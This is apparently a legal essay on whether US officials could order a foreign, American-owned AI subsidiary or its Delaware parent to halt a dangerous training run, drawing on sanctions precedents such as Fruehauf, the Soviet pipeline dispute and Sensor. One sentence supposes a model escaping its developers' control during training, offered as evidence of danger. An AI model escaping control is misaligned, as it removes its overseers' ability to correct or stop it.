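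The Treasury could use the same wording for AI. After the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, it issued sanctions with nearly the same definition as the Cuba rule, as the copy on CustomsMobile shows. It cited several statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US law for peacetime sanctions. A halt order under that act could use the same words to define whom it covers, though this would not settle whether the United States had jurisdiction over them under international law.

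### Why officials would want the power

A government that regulates only companies formed under its own law gives them a reason to form new ones elsewhere. Magnuson (2016), in *Unilateral Corporate Regulation*, gives the example of inversions, in which US companies buy foreign ones and reincorporate abroad, in some cases cutting their tax rate from 35 to 12 per cent. Moving a training run can be easier than an inversion, because a developer that expects a halt order can form a company overseas, give it copies of the code and the half-trained model, and rent chips in the new company's name.

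This is a good reason to stop evasion, but not to regulate every foreign company that Americans control. The EU manages with a narrower rule: according to Li, its sanctions do not cover the foreign subsidiaries of EU companies, except perhaps where the subsidiary is merely the parent's alter ego or the parent uses it to evade the sanctions. Under a rule like that, the United States could pursue the developer that moved its run to escape an order, but not a subsidiary that had operated a local data centre for years before an order was considered.

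Advocates of control also argue that it matches economic reality. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary may choose the model, supply the engineers and pay for the chips, while the subsidiary signs the electricity contract. FindLaw's *Current Issues Regarding Corporate Governance and Multinational Corporations* contrasts an "enterprise" approach, which would treat such a group as one business, with an "entity" approach, in which each country applies its own law to companies formed there. It calls the enterprise approach the minority view.

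American courts also usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate, so US officials who claim to regulate foreign companies because Americans control them would be asking other governments to ignore a separation that US courts enforce. The courts apply it even when the owner is a foreign state. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), two chemical companies that Israel had owned through intermediate companies wanted the procedural protections US law gives to a foreign state's companies. The Supreme Court denied them these protections because Israel had not held the shares directly. It also said that a parent does not own its subsidiary's assets merely because it owns the shares.

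Another argument for the claim is that people harmed by these companies would hold the United States responsible. If a model trained in Riyadh by an American-owned company were used to attack a hospital in Brazil, Brazilians would probably complain to Washington, even though the company was legally Saudi. European governments accept part of this reasoning. France's duty of vigilance law of 2017 requires large French companies to plan for serious harm to people or the environment caused by companies they control, including those abroad. But the law puts the duty on the French parent, so it supports holding parents responsible for their groups and gives little support for direct orders to foreign subsidiaries. International law also does not generally hold a state liable for what its companies' foreign subsidiaries do, so the United States could not argue that it needs the power to avoid liability.

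### The objection that control is not nationality

Ruys and Ryngaert, professors of international law in Belgium and the Netherlands, call the US claim an improper use of the nationality principle, because a company's nationality follows its place of incorporation. They cite earlier criticism by Vaughan Lowe, Régis Bismuth and Jeffrey Meyer, and Ryngaert's own book on jurisdiction. They also argue that the claim fails the more general requirement that a state have a substantial connection to the conduct it regulates.

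These critics accept some forms of US pressure. Ruys and Ryngaert accept that a state may usually refuse foreign companies access to its markets, banks and public contracts, even because of what they did elsewhere. Treaties aside, Lowe saw no general legal objection to the United States refusing entry to anyone it chooses. Meyer would presume sanctions lawful if they regulate only what Americans do inside the United States. On this view, the US government could threaten to cut a subsidiary off from American banks unless it stopped a training run, but could not fine it for continuing, even though its managers might fear the threat more than the fine.

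Ruys and Ryngaert rely on *Barcelona Traction* and the International Law Commission's draft Article 9 for their account of corporate nationality. US lawyers have a serious reply, which is that both concern diplomatic protection. In *Barcelona Traction*, the Court decided which state may bring a claim for an injured company, not which state may regulate it. The opening words of draft Article 9 limit it to diplomatic protection.

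There is good reason to treat diplomatic protection and regulation differently, because the law prefers a single claimant for each injury, while states' powers to regulate normally overlap. Saudi Arabia has power over an American citizen working in Riyadh because the work happens there, and the United States has power over the same person because of citizenship. A company could therefore be Saudi for the purposes of protection and still be subject to some American rules. The judges in *Barcelona Traction* did not treat the two subjects as identical either. In a separate opinion, Judge Fitzmaurice discussed the limits on a state's jurisdiction as a distinct issue, and thought states had to show "moderation and restraint" in cases with a foreign element.

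The host state can answer that the Court's reasoning applies to regulation even though its decision does not. The judges started from the company's separate legal personality, which still exists when the dispute is about regulation. They also worried that competing claims would cause insecurity in international business. Contradictory orders could cause more, because two states that both want compensation can share the money, but a subsidiary cannot both stop and continue a training run. The host state could add that "nationality" ought to mean the same thing in both settings unless there is evidence of a separate rule for regulation, and that US practice alone cannot create one.

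The reply that *Barcelona Traction* concerned diplomatic protection weakens the host state's best authority, but how much this helps the United States depends on which side has the burden of proof. In *Lotus* (1927), a case about Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice said that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad unless a rule forbids it. If that is still the law, the host state must find a prohibition, and *Barcelona Traction* does not contain an explicit one. Most writers now require the regulating state to show a recognised link instead. US lawyers would then have to prove that ownership is such a link, and they could not do so by showing that *Barcelona Traction* was about a different subject.

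### Section 414 of the 1987 Restatement

American lawyers tried to define a middle position in section 414 of the Third Restatement, which covers foreign branches and subsidiaries. The American Law Institute's members adopted the Restatement unanimously in May 1986. Meessen (1988), one of the Restatement's foreign advisers, wrote in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement* that section 414 concerned every kind of regulation that uses the link between parent and subsidiary, including export controls, anti-corruption law and bank supervision. He thought the section relied on the nationality principle. He also warned that a restatement is not a source of law, and that its account of international law is persuasive only as far as lawyers outside the United States accept it.

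Section 414 allows a company's home state to regulate its foreign branches for limited purposes. But a state may not ordinarily regulate a company formed under foreign law, such as a subsidiary, on the ground that the state's own nationals own or control it. The section does, however, describe two situations in which such regulation may be reasonable.

The less controversial form of regulation consists of orders to the parent about matters such as uniform accounting, disclosure to investors and consolidated tax returns. A parent needs information from its subsidiaries to report its group's finances, and such orders leave the subsidiaries free to run their businesses, which a halt order does not.

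The other situation covers exceptional cases, in which a state may direct either the parent or the subsidiary. Whether it may do so depends on all the relevant factors, and section 414 names these:

- how far the regulation is essential to a programme that furthers a major national interest;
- how far the programme can work only if it also covers foreign subsidiaries;
- how far the regulation conflicts, or is likely to conflict, with the law or policy of the state where the subsidiary is established.

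A state has a heavier burden of showing that its order is reasonable if it addresses the order to the subsidiary instead of the parent. But Li explains that, according to the official comments on section 414, the addressee does not by itself determine whether an order is lawful. If it did, officials could make an unlawful rule lawful by rewriting it to address the parent.

Exceptional cases must also pass the general test of reasonableness in section 403 and are subject to section 441, on compulsion by foreign governments. Under section 441, a state generally may not forbid someone to do in another country what that country's law requires. This limit would become important if the host state ordered the subsidiary to keep training.

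### A halt order against Variant A

Suppose the US government orders the wholly owned subsidiary to pause a training run for ninety days because the model may be able to help make biological weapons. Preventing such an attack is clearly a major national interest, but it is less clear that the order is part of a programme. If the US government lets other developers train comparable models in Texas, the host state can say that the US has singled out one data centre. An order that applied the same published danger threshold to every American developer, at home and abroad, would be easier to defend.

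The order must also be essential. US officials would have to explain why they could not protect the public by testing the finished model, securing its weights or asking the host government to supervise the run. This would be easier if they had evidence that training itself was dangerous, for example if the model had already escaped its developers' control during the run.

The United States has a stronger argument that its programme would not work unless it covered foreign subsidiaries. Companies could easily avoid a limit that applied only inside the United States by training a model abroad and copying it back within hours. The host state could reply that the programme will have gaps anyway, since Chinese and Emirati developers can train similar models without American permission. That weakens the US case, but if only a few companies can train such models and most of them are American, controlling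 the American ones would still delay the models' development.

Whether US regulation conflicts with the host state's law or policy depends partly on what the host state does. If the host state merely permits training, the subsidiary can obey both governments by stopping, so under the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hartford Fire* (1993) there would be no conflict. But section 414 also covers conflicts with policy. A government that has subsidised the data centre, reserved electricity for it and announced a national AI strategy has a policy, even if no law requires anyone to train a model. That government would still be wise to object early and in writing, since US officials could take its silence as a sign that it does not object.

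Section 403 adds its own list of considerations. The table applies them to the same order.

| Consideration in section 403 | Application to Variant A |
|---|---|
| Link between the activity and US territory | Favours the host state, where the chips are. Remote supervision from California helps the United States; predicted harm helps only if it is direct and foreseeable. |
| Links between the United States and those responsible or those it wants to protect | Favours the United States if the parent designed the run, less so if local managers did. Americans are among the people at risk. |
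| Importance of the regulation, and whether other states regulate the activity and accept the need to | Favours the United States on importance. The rest depends on whether other governments also restrict dangerous training. |
| Justified expectations | Mixed. The host state may have invested on the strength of US chip licences, but the developer knew those licences had conditions. |
| Importance to the international system | Favours the United States if the danger really crosses borders. |
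| Consistency with international traditions | Favours the host state, because control-based jurisdiction is contested even for sanctions. |
| Another state's interest in regulating | Favours the host state strongly. |
| Likelihood of conflict with another state's regulation | Favours the host state if it has objected or has its own rules for AI training. |

If both governments have reasonable claims but their rules conflict, section 403 requires each to weigh its own interest against the other's and to give way if the other's is clearly greater. It provides no rule for cases where each government believes its own interest is greater, which is the most likely outcome here.

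On balance, the United States would have a plausible case for a short, well-evidenced pause that formed part of a general safety programme, but a poor one for an indefinite halt meant to preserve its lead over other countries. Even the plausible case is harder to make when the order goes to the subsidiary. In Variant A the parent can usually stop the run itself, so officials would have to explain why they did not order the parent to do so. They would need to order the subsidiary directly mainly when the parent had lost practical control, perhaps because the host government had installed its own managers. By then the conflict with host-state policy would be obvious, and the subsidiary would hardly be under American control.

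### What the 2018 Restatement changed

In 2018, the American Law Institute published new sections on jurisdiction in its Fourth Restatement. They kept the power to regulate nationals abroad but included no separate section on foreign subsidiaries to replace section 414. A host state can still cite section 414, which dates from 1987, as evidence of what leading American lawyers once thought international law required. US lawyers will answer that the Fourth Restatement did not repeat the rule. But the omission gives them little support, because the new sections dropped the exception for major national interests as well as the prohibition.

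The Restatement changed its treatment of reasonableness more openly. The Third Restatement had presented it as a limit set by international law. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that section 405 of the new version treats it as a matter of how US courts interpret American statutes. The drafters had concluded that states do not balance their interests case by case out of legal duty. Ryngaert agrees, having found only two decisions that support such a duty, one German and one American. But he criticises the result as parochial, because American judges may call interference with another state reasonable when it advances a legitimate US interest, even if the other state's interest is greater. He would rather derive a duty of reasonableness from general principles of international law, such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abusing rights.

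The drafters also added a more general requirement in section 407, under which customary international law allows a state to regulate if it has a "genuine connection" to the subject of the regulation. This will usually be a familiar link, such as territory or nationality, but Ryngaert notes that the wording leaves room for new ones if enough states accept them. US lawyers could therefore defend control-based jurisdiction without claiming that the subsidiary is American, by arguing that complete ownership, with daily direction from California, is a genuine connection. They would still need evidence that other states accept this, and two disputed sanctions programmes provide little.

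In an American court, the host state's lawyers might do better with section 404, under which courts presume that federal statutes apply only within US territory unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. Congress did so for Iran when it included foreign subsidiaries in the 2012 act. Officials who based a halt order on general emergency powers would have to show that the old phrase about persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" was clear enough. If it was, section 406 would require American courts to apply the statute even if it breached international law, and the host state would have to pursue the breach elsewhere.

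## The European objection, from Fruehauf to the Soviet pipeline and after

The United States cannot make control-based jurisdiction lawful under international law by writing it into its own statutes. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, comes from what states do and what they accept as law. European governments and courts have had several chances to accept or reject the US claim, because many of the subsidiaries that Washington wanted to control were European. In 1982 they rejected it forcefully. Their record before and since is less consistent, so a host state planning to cite Europe against a halt order would need to know which parts of that record it can rely on.

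### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

In the mid-1960s Fruehauf-France, a French company with a majority of American shareholders, had an order from the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export the goods to China. The United States had an embargo on China, so the Treasury told the American parent, Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, to stop the sale. The Treasury relied on the parent's control of the French company and, as Li notes, on the nationality of the French company's directors. The group's international arm passed the instruction on to Fruehauf-France. Berliet refused to cancel the order and threatened to sue.

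Ruys and Ryngaert describe the goods as buses, while Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* lists trailers, semi-trailers and other truck equipment. Trailers are much more likely, since Fruehauf made them.

Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and cancelling the contract would have exposed the company to a claim for more than five million francs in damages. If the company collapsed, over 600 French employees would lose their jobs. Its president, Raoul Massardy, resigned, and the French directors, who were in a minority on the board, took the dispute to the local commercial court. The court put a temporary administrator in charge and directed the company to complete the contract. The parent appealed to the Court of Appeal in Paris and lost in May 1965. The US authorities then stopped trying to enforce the order against the parent, which no longer had the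 control that the Treasury had told it to use.

The court in *Fruehauf* decided a question of French company law. The American directors had argued that a court should not impose the minority's view on the management, so the judges had to decide whether the majority could use its power in a way that might destroy the company. Li points out that they did not rely on international law at all, but weighed the interests of the American shareholders against the jobs. They could have reached the same result if the parent had wanted to cancel the contract for its own reasons and the Treasury had never been involved. Lawyers often cite the case as a European rejection of control-based jurisdiction, as Ruys and Ryngaert do, but that overstates what the court decided.

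*Fruehauf* is still useful to a host state, because the state's courts could keep a subsidiary working without first deciding what international law requires. The case would help local directors most in a joint venture where the US partner had appointed a majority of the board. It fits Variant A, the wholly owned subsidiary, less well. Fruehauf-France owed its trailers to an outside customer, whereas an AI developer's subsidiary usually trains the model for its own parent. If the parent cancels its order, nobody outside the group loses a contract, unless the subsidiary has also promised computing time or a finished model to local customers. The argument from jobs would also be weaker, because a data centre employs few people for the money invested in it.

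An administrator might also find it harder to complete a training run than to build trailers. Trailers take a workshop and people who know how to build them, while a training run may depend on engineers in California and on software that the parent can switch off from there.

### The Soviet pipeline

The biggest dispute was over a pipeline to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. After the Polish authorities imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to it. He extended the restrictions in June 1982. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) links the extension to a summit at Versailles, after which US officials announced a common Western policy on trade with the Soviet Union. President François Mitterrand then denied that the policy would affect French lending to Moscow.

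The Commerce Department's regulations of 22 June added two groups of exports to the ban:

- oil and gas equipment of non-American origin, if the exporter was a foreign company that Americans owned or controlled;
- equipment that foreign companies made with American technology under licence, even if they had no American shareholders.

The ownership rule used almost the same words as the Treasury's Cuba regulations. Its list of relevant owners included anyone actually in the United States, so, as Cogswell observed, a French owner on holiday there could bring a French company under the ban. The pipeline regulations also applied to contracts already signed, so a company that obeyed them might owe damages to its Soviet customer.

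Britain and France told their companies to carry on. Dresser France, whose position resembled Variant A, did so. It was a French company with a French factory, and almost all its shares belonged to a Liechtenstein company wholly owned by Dresser Industries, a Delaware corporation based in Dallas. Dresser France had agreed to supply 21 compressors, the machines that push gas along a pipeline, using technology licensed from Dresser Industries in 1976. The French government requisitioned the compressors. According to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984), the company shipped three of them to Riga on 26 August 1982.

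Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department applied for a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. A hearing commissioner in the department granted it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas technology. Over the following weeks it obtained orders against firms in three other countries.

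| Date of order (1982) | Company | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Dresser France | Shipped three compressors |
| 26 August | Creusot-Loire, France | Took part in the same shipment |
| 4 September | Nuovo Pignone, Italy | Exported two gas turbines with General Electric rotors |
| 9 September | John Brown Engineering, Scotland | Exported six gas turbines with General Electric rotors |
| 5 October | AEG-Kanis, West Germany | Exported two turbines with rotors made under a General Electric licence |
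| 5 October | Mannesmann Anlagenbau, West Germany | Exported the same two turbines |

Only Dresser France was an American subsidiary. The ban covered the other companies because they used American parts or technology, so their defiance shows resistance to a different US claim, the claim to control American goods and know-how abroad.

Dresser Industries and Dresser France asked a federal court in Washington to block the denial order. They argued that the French company was beyond US jurisdiction, at least when the government's purpose was foreign policy and not national security. They also argued that Dresser France should not be punished for obeying the French requisition. The government answered that Dresser France had encouraged the French authorities to issue the requisition and had not shown that it tried to avoid it.

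On nationality, the government asked the court to prefer "substance over mere formality" and look at who really controlled the company. It had good evidence, because the president of the American group's compressor division testified to having the authority to tell Dresser France whether to obey the requisition. Appleton reports that this executive chose to disregard the American controls. US officials would look for similar evidence in a dispute over a halt order, and they would probably find it in a company whose engineers in California supervise the run every day.

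The court refused the injunctions in two rulings without deciding whether the United States had jurisdiction over Dresser France. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, so the court never had to decide the question. Appleton judged the sanctions an overwhelming failure. European resistance was clearly one reason for the retreat, but the United States did not concede the legal point and kept the same ownership rule for Cuba.

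The denial orders also show how the US government can respond when it has failed to stop a foreign subsidiary. The ship carrying the three compressors had already left, so the government could only punish the defiance. A training run gives officials more time than a shipment that can leave port in an afternoon. A run with weeks of computation left also needs weeks of spare parts, software and technical support, much of it American.

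### The Community's argument against the ownership rule

Two weeks before Dresser France's shipment, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had sent the State Department a formal protest. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R*, dated 12 August 1982, remain the fullest official European statement against control-based jurisdiction. The argument about subsidiaries, set out in paragraphs 4 to 14, runs as follows:

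- International law generally accepts two bases for jurisdiction: territory and nationality.
- The regulations covered what companies did in the Community, outside US territory.
- A company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation and its registered office. In *Barcelona Traction* the International Court of Justice confirmed these criteria and found that other tests lacked general acceptance.
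- Most of the subsidiaries had been incorporated in other countries, notably the Community's member states, and had their registered offices there, so they were not American.
- The protective principle and the effects doctrine, which fewer states accept, did not apply either. The US government had used its foreign-policy powers and not its national-security powers, and European sales to the Soviet Union had no direct, foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States.
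- The regulations therefore had no valid basis in international law.

The Community's conclusion follows from its premises, but the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about corporate nationality. In a footnote, the Community accepted that a state's power over its nationals sometimes overlaps with another state's power over its territory, and that international law allows this in some instances. So if the subsidiaries had been American, their operating in Europe would not by itself have made the regulations unlawful.

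That premise is also the least secure. US lawyers could answer, as they can whenever a host state cites *Barcelona Traction*, that the case was about diplomatic protection. The Community anticipated this objection but answered it in one sentence, saying without explaining why that the decision "reflects a general principle of international law". It also simplified what the Court had said about other tests. In a passage Appleton quotes, the judges rejected any absolute test of a genuine connection but added that the links with one state sometimes "have to be weighed against those of another". Appleton concludes that the place of incorporation carried the most weight in the judgment but was not the only factor.

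A stronger part of the protest concerned the right to make policy. The Community had its own trade policy towards the Soviet Union, and it complained that the regulations "pressed into service" European companies to carry out the American one. It also complained that these companies would have to ask Washington for permission to export European goods made with European technology. A host state with a national AI strategy could make much the same complaint about a halt order without having to win the argument over the subsidiary's nationality. However, interference with a policy is harder to define as a breach of law than regulation without jurisdiction.

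The Community also accused the United States of inconsistency. American law forbade US companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries, and the Community thought the pipeline regulations went further than such a boycott, because they prohibited the trade outright, whereas a boycotting state only refuses to deal with companies that trade with its enemy. This legal argument is weaker than it looks, because the US government can oppose a practice without believing it to be unlawful. Ruys and Ryngaert note that the United States passed laws against the Arab League's boycott of companies dealing with Israel but did not call that boycott a violation of international law.

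Some of the protest would not apply to a halt order. The Community could quickly dismiss the protective principle because the US government had not claimed that the pipeline threatened national security. Officials trying to stop a dangerous training run would make that claim from the start.

### Sensor and the 1956 treaty

Five weeks after the protest, a Dutch court gave the Community's position its clearest judicial support. The case, reported in English as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), began as an ordinary contract dispute. Sensor, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Houston, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones bound for the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help prospectors find oil and gas. Sensor said that the American embargo prevented it from delivering, and the buyer asked the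 District Court in The Hague to order delivery.

Dutch law governed the contract, but the court could sometimes give effect to another country's mandatory rules under Dutch conflict-of-laws rules, which determine what law a court applies in a case with links abroad. It therefore had to decide whether the United States had any right to apply its regulations to the sale, and on 17 September 1982 it examined the possible grounds.

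On the nationality principle, the court turned to the 1956 treaty between the United States and the Netherlands, which treats a company formed in one country under that country's law as a company of that country. Sensor had been formed in the Netherlands under Dutch law, so the United States had agreed to treat it as Dutch. The court left open whether a rule might be acceptable if it applied only to Americans who set up foreign companies to evade an embargo, but nothing suggested that Sensor had been set up for that purpose.

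The court rejected the protective principle because the embargo served American foreign policy. Appleton summarises the holding as allowing the United States to use that principle against an American-owned subsidiary only to protect its security or creditworthiness. The court also rejected the effects doctrine, because sending Dutch geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States. Finding no recognised basis for the American rule, it ordered Sensor to deliver.

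*Sensor* is much better authority against control-based jurisdiction than *Fruehauf*, because the court decided the point and explained why. But the decision came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings between two companies, and the US government was not a party. On nationality, the court also relied on a treaty. A host state without a similar treaty would have to show that the same rule exists in customary law, which would again raise the argument over *Barcelona Traction*.

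Where such a treaty exists, the host state could also cite *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 1982, a week before the pipeline regulations. A New York company wholly owned by a Japanese one had invoked a similar treaty with Japan to escape American employment discrimination law. The Court held that the company was American because it was incorporated in New York. US officials would have difficulty explaining why incorporation decides the nationality of a Japanese-owned company in New York but not of an American-owned company in The Hague.

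Two of the Dutch court's reservations would matter in a dispute over AI. The court left open an exception for evasion, which would cover a developer that had moved a half-finished training run into a new foreign company to escape a halt order. It also accepted that a real security threat could justify jurisdiction, so the United States could argue that the model posed such a threat.

### Later judgments in Europe

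Other European courts have not developed consistent case law from these two cases, and their results vary. According to Li, they usually decide such disputes under contract law and conflict-of-laws rules, without asking whether the United States has exceeded its jurisdiction.

The later case closest to Variant A comes from Hamburg. An insurer, by then part of an American group, admitted that its policy covered damage to a cargo of Iranian goods but said that US sanctions prevented it from paying. In 2014 the regional court ordered it to pay. A Frankfurt appeal court had taken a similar view in 2011, in a dispute over a bank transfer that both US and EU rules on Iran required the bank to stop. The court treated the US rules as a possible violation of other states' sovereignty and gave priority to the EU rules, though Li finds its reasoning imprecise.

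An English judge reached the opposite result in 2019, allowing a British borrower to withhold interest from a lender whose owner was on a US sanctions list, because paying might have exposed the borrower to US sanctions. The borrower was not American-owned, so the judgment does not endorse control-based jurisdiction, but it shows that a European company can sometimes rely on American pressure as an excuse in its own courts.

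The most awkward precedent for a host state is a German case that predates all of these. In 1960 the Federal Court of Justice held that contracts violating the American embargo on the Eastern bloc were void because they were contrary to good morals. It reasoned that the embargo protected the entire free West, including West Germany. A judge who believed that a training run threatened everyone could reason the same way about an order to halt it. The host state would then have to explain to its own courts why its interests differed from those the order protected.

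### Protest and silence since 1982

European governments only sometimes defended their 1982 position when the United States used control-based jurisdiction again, which suggests that the position had not become a settled rule.

| Year | US action | Did Europe share the policy behind it? | Official European reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Pipeline controls cover American-owned subsidiaries | No | Formal protest; Britain and France tell companies to continue |
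| 2012 | Iran sanctions cover American-owned subsidiaries | Largely | No protest |
| 2014 | Nearly $6 million settlement with CWT over Cuba | No | No protest from the Netherlands or France |
| 2018 | Iran sanctions return after the US leaves the nuclear agreement | No | EU condemns them as contrary to international law |

The EU's silence in 2012 stands out because the new rule expressly covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and Europe had reserved its position even on a milder version in 1982. The sanctions of the hostage crisis had used a similar definition, so Li is not quite right to call the 2012 rule the first measure against Iran to cover such companies. The European Communities noted in 1982 that those earlier sanctions had largely exempted companies incorporated abroad, but added in a footnote that they did not agree in principle with the way the American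 rules on Cuba and Iran dealt with extraterritoriality.

CWT, the Dutch travel company that settled with the US Treasury over trips to Cuba, had its global headquarters in France. Neither the Dutch nor the French government protested, although the Treasury penalized the subsidiary itself rather than its American owners. CWT's French arm had even told its staff to comply with the American embargo, and it parted with two regional directors over the breach.

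The EU did object in 2018, when it added the restored Iran sanctions to the list in its 1996 regulation, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign measures. The European Commission said that the American measures were contrary to international law in so far as they "unduly affect" the interests of people and companies established in the EU. But Li notes that the Commission did not separate the rule on American-owned subsidiaries from other sanctions that apply to foreign companies with no American owners. The EU may therefore have been objecting to control-based jurisdiction, or mainly to those other sanctions. Ruys and Ryngaert report that some European officials did not think the penalties were unlawful.

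Li explains the pattern partly by policy. In 2012 the EU was imposing heavy sanctions on Iran, and European companies were already leaving. By 2018 they had begun to invest again, and the EU was trying to save the nuclear agreement. Any objection under international law would have been as strong in 2012 as in 2018, but US sanctions now undermined a policy Europe wanted to keep.

European governments opposed the American embargo on Cuba, so agreement with American policy does not explain their silence over CWT. Li therefore adds that the law is unsettled. The United States could achieve much the same result by punishing the American parent for what its subsidiary does, so governments may hesitate to call direct regulation of the subsidiary plainly illegal.

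This second explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because governments keep quiet for many reasons. Ruys and Ryngaert discuss a similar silence over the large penalties that European banks paid for moving dollars through the United States. They suggest that governments saw a company's exposure to sanctions as a private matter, and that their own sanctions had become similar to the American ones. When President François Hollande complained in 2014 about the fine on the French bank BNP Paribas, he objected to its size, not to American jurisdiction. CWT had settled, so the Dutch government had no case to join, and the company might not have welcomed its help.

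In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission said that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it. In 2012 the EU certainly knew about the Iran rule, but it had less reason to protest because the penalties fell on American parents and it agreed with the rule's aim. The CWT case called for a reaction more clearly. But the EU's 1996 regulation had listed the Cuba sanctions for eighteen years by then, and a government that has already put its objection into legislation does not have to repeat it after every fine.

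The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is harder to reconcile with Europe's objection. In it, the United States promised to "license" American-owned foreign companies to do business with Iran. Britain, France, Germany and the EU helped negotiate that text, so US lawyers could cite it as European acceptance that the United States has the power to forbid such business. The better reading is that the European negotiators wanted the trade to resume and did not care what the Americans called the permission, though they missed an obvious opportunity to say that European companies did not need it.

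Europe has not protested consistently enough to prove a settled customary rule against control-based jurisdiction. But it protested in 1982 and 2018, and objected to the Cuba sanctions in between, so its silence at other times has not given the United States a right to regulate American-owned companies everywhere. Both sides can argue that the question is open, in which case the answer may depend on who has to prove a rule.

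Europe's silence also does not bind the UAE or Saudi Arabia, whose own conduct would matter more in a dispute about a data centre in either country. Their governments can learn from Europe's mistake, which was to object mainly when it disliked the policy. If a Gulf government lets a US order stop one training run because it also finds the model alarming, and says nothing about jurisdiction, it will have a weaker objection when Washington stops a run the Gulf government wants to continue. It could avoid this by halting the first run under its own law, or by stating in writing that it is cooperating without accepting the American claim of jurisdiction.

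### Whom the EU's own sanctions bind

The EU's own sanctions are more consistent evidence of its views than its protests are. Since 2008 the EU has used a largely standard clause to define who is bound by its sanctions. Outside EU territory, the clause covers nationals of member states and companies formed under a member state's law. It therefore covers a European company's foreign branches but ordinarily not its foreign subsidiaries.

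The omission of a control test from the rules on who must obey the sanctions looks deliberate, because the EU used ownership and control in its Iran sanctions to decide which companies counted as Iranian and were therefore targets. Li adds that the Finnish and Belgian authorities have said publicly that the sanctions do not bind foreign subsidiaries. Li also notes that the EU's General Court said in passing in 2013 that they do not affect the conduct of banks established and constituted outside the EU.

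A host state can cite this consistency to answer the charge that Europe objects to control-based jurisdiction only when Americans use it. But the consistency does not prove that the EU believes the law forbids such jurisdiction, since a government may decline to regulate foreign subsidiaries to avoid quarrels with other governments, or because it could not enforce the rules.

The EU has since moved a little closer to American practice. In June 2024 it amended its Russia sanctions to require European companies to use their best efforts to ensure that foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the restrictions. The duty binds only the European parent, but it is meant to influence what the foreign subsidiary does. European governments would therefore find it harder to object in principle to a halt order addressed to the Delaware parent than to one addressed to its subsidiary.

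## Orders addressed to the US parent company

A Delaware parent company is undisputedly American. If US officials tell it to "ensure that your subsidiary stops training", they do not have to claim that the subsidiary is American too, so the host state can't use its simplest objection, which is to deny that claim. But the order would stop the same machines as one addressed to the subsidiary, so the host state can still argue that the US government is regulating foreign conduct through an American intermediary.

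The usual view is that a state may give orders to its own companies. De Schutter argues in *Sovereignty-plus in the Era of Interdependence* (2010) that a rule requiring a parent to control its subsidiaries "raises no question of extraterritoriality", because the state binds only its own company and any effects abroad are indirect.

That argument fits a halt order poorly. De Schutter was defending rules that make parent companies prevent human rights abuses, and he expected those rules to help host states regulate powerful foreign investors. An order to stop a training run that the host state wants to continue would work against that state. He also acknowledged in a footnote that contradictory obligations from two states might need a separate solution.

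### Li's comparison

Li tests the usual answer by comparing two rules. The first, an actual US rule, forbids foreign companies that Americans own or control to deal with Iran. The second, a hypothetical rule, would penalise an American company whenever a foreign company it owned or controlled knowingly dealt with Iran. Critics call the first rule unlawful because it addresses foreign companies, while the second looks like ordinary regulation of an American company. But under either rule, the parent would tell the subsidiary to stop dealing with Iran, and the subsidiary would comply. Li concludes that both rules regulate the same conduct and that international law should treat them alike.

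US officials could draft a halt order in the same two ways. They could order a subsidiary in Riyadh to stop training, or they could fine its Delaware parent $10 million for every day the training continued.

Congress has already passed a rule similar to Li's hypothetical one. De Schutter notes that under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, if an American employer controls a foreign company that discriminates against disabled workers, the employer is presumed to have discriminated. But the act also excuses discrimination in a foreign workplace if compliance would break that country's law. A halt order with a similar exception would avoid the worst conflicts, but the host state could then defeat it by requiring the training to continue.

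US officials have also switched between the two methods when enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. Li describes cases in which they held parents liable for bribes by foreign subsidiaries without alleging that the parents knew, arguing that the subsidiaries were their agents. In 2005 they used the same theory to charge a Chinese subsidiary, DPC Tianjin, directly. Li found no government that had protested against this practice. US lawyers could cite the lack of protest to support halt orders, but it is weak evidence because few governments want to defend bribing hospital staff.

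### Whether the addressee matters

Li considers the objection that the addressee determines whom the United States can punish, and answers that this affects only enforcement, because the rules still cover the same conduct. This answer is convincing if the subsidiary does whatever its parent says, but less so if they disagree. A subsidiary that ignores an order addressed to it breaks US law, and its managers might risk arrest if they travel to the United States. If the order is addressed only to the parent, the subsidiary breaks no US law by continuing the same conduct.

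The difference is greatest when the parent has lost control. If a host-state court put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary, as the French court did in *Fruehauf*, the parent could no longer carry out an order addressed to it, while an order to the subsidiary would still apply. Li's two rules are therefore equivalent only while the parent can make the subsidiary comply.

The host state could rightly reply that its interests suffer equally whichever company the order addresses, because the training stops either way. But this harm does not show that the order is unlawful. If a change in US tax law led an American parent to close a foreign factory, the host state would have no legal complaint about the change. US lawyers could use the distinction between interests and rights in *Barcelona Traction* to ask which of the host state's rights the order breaches.

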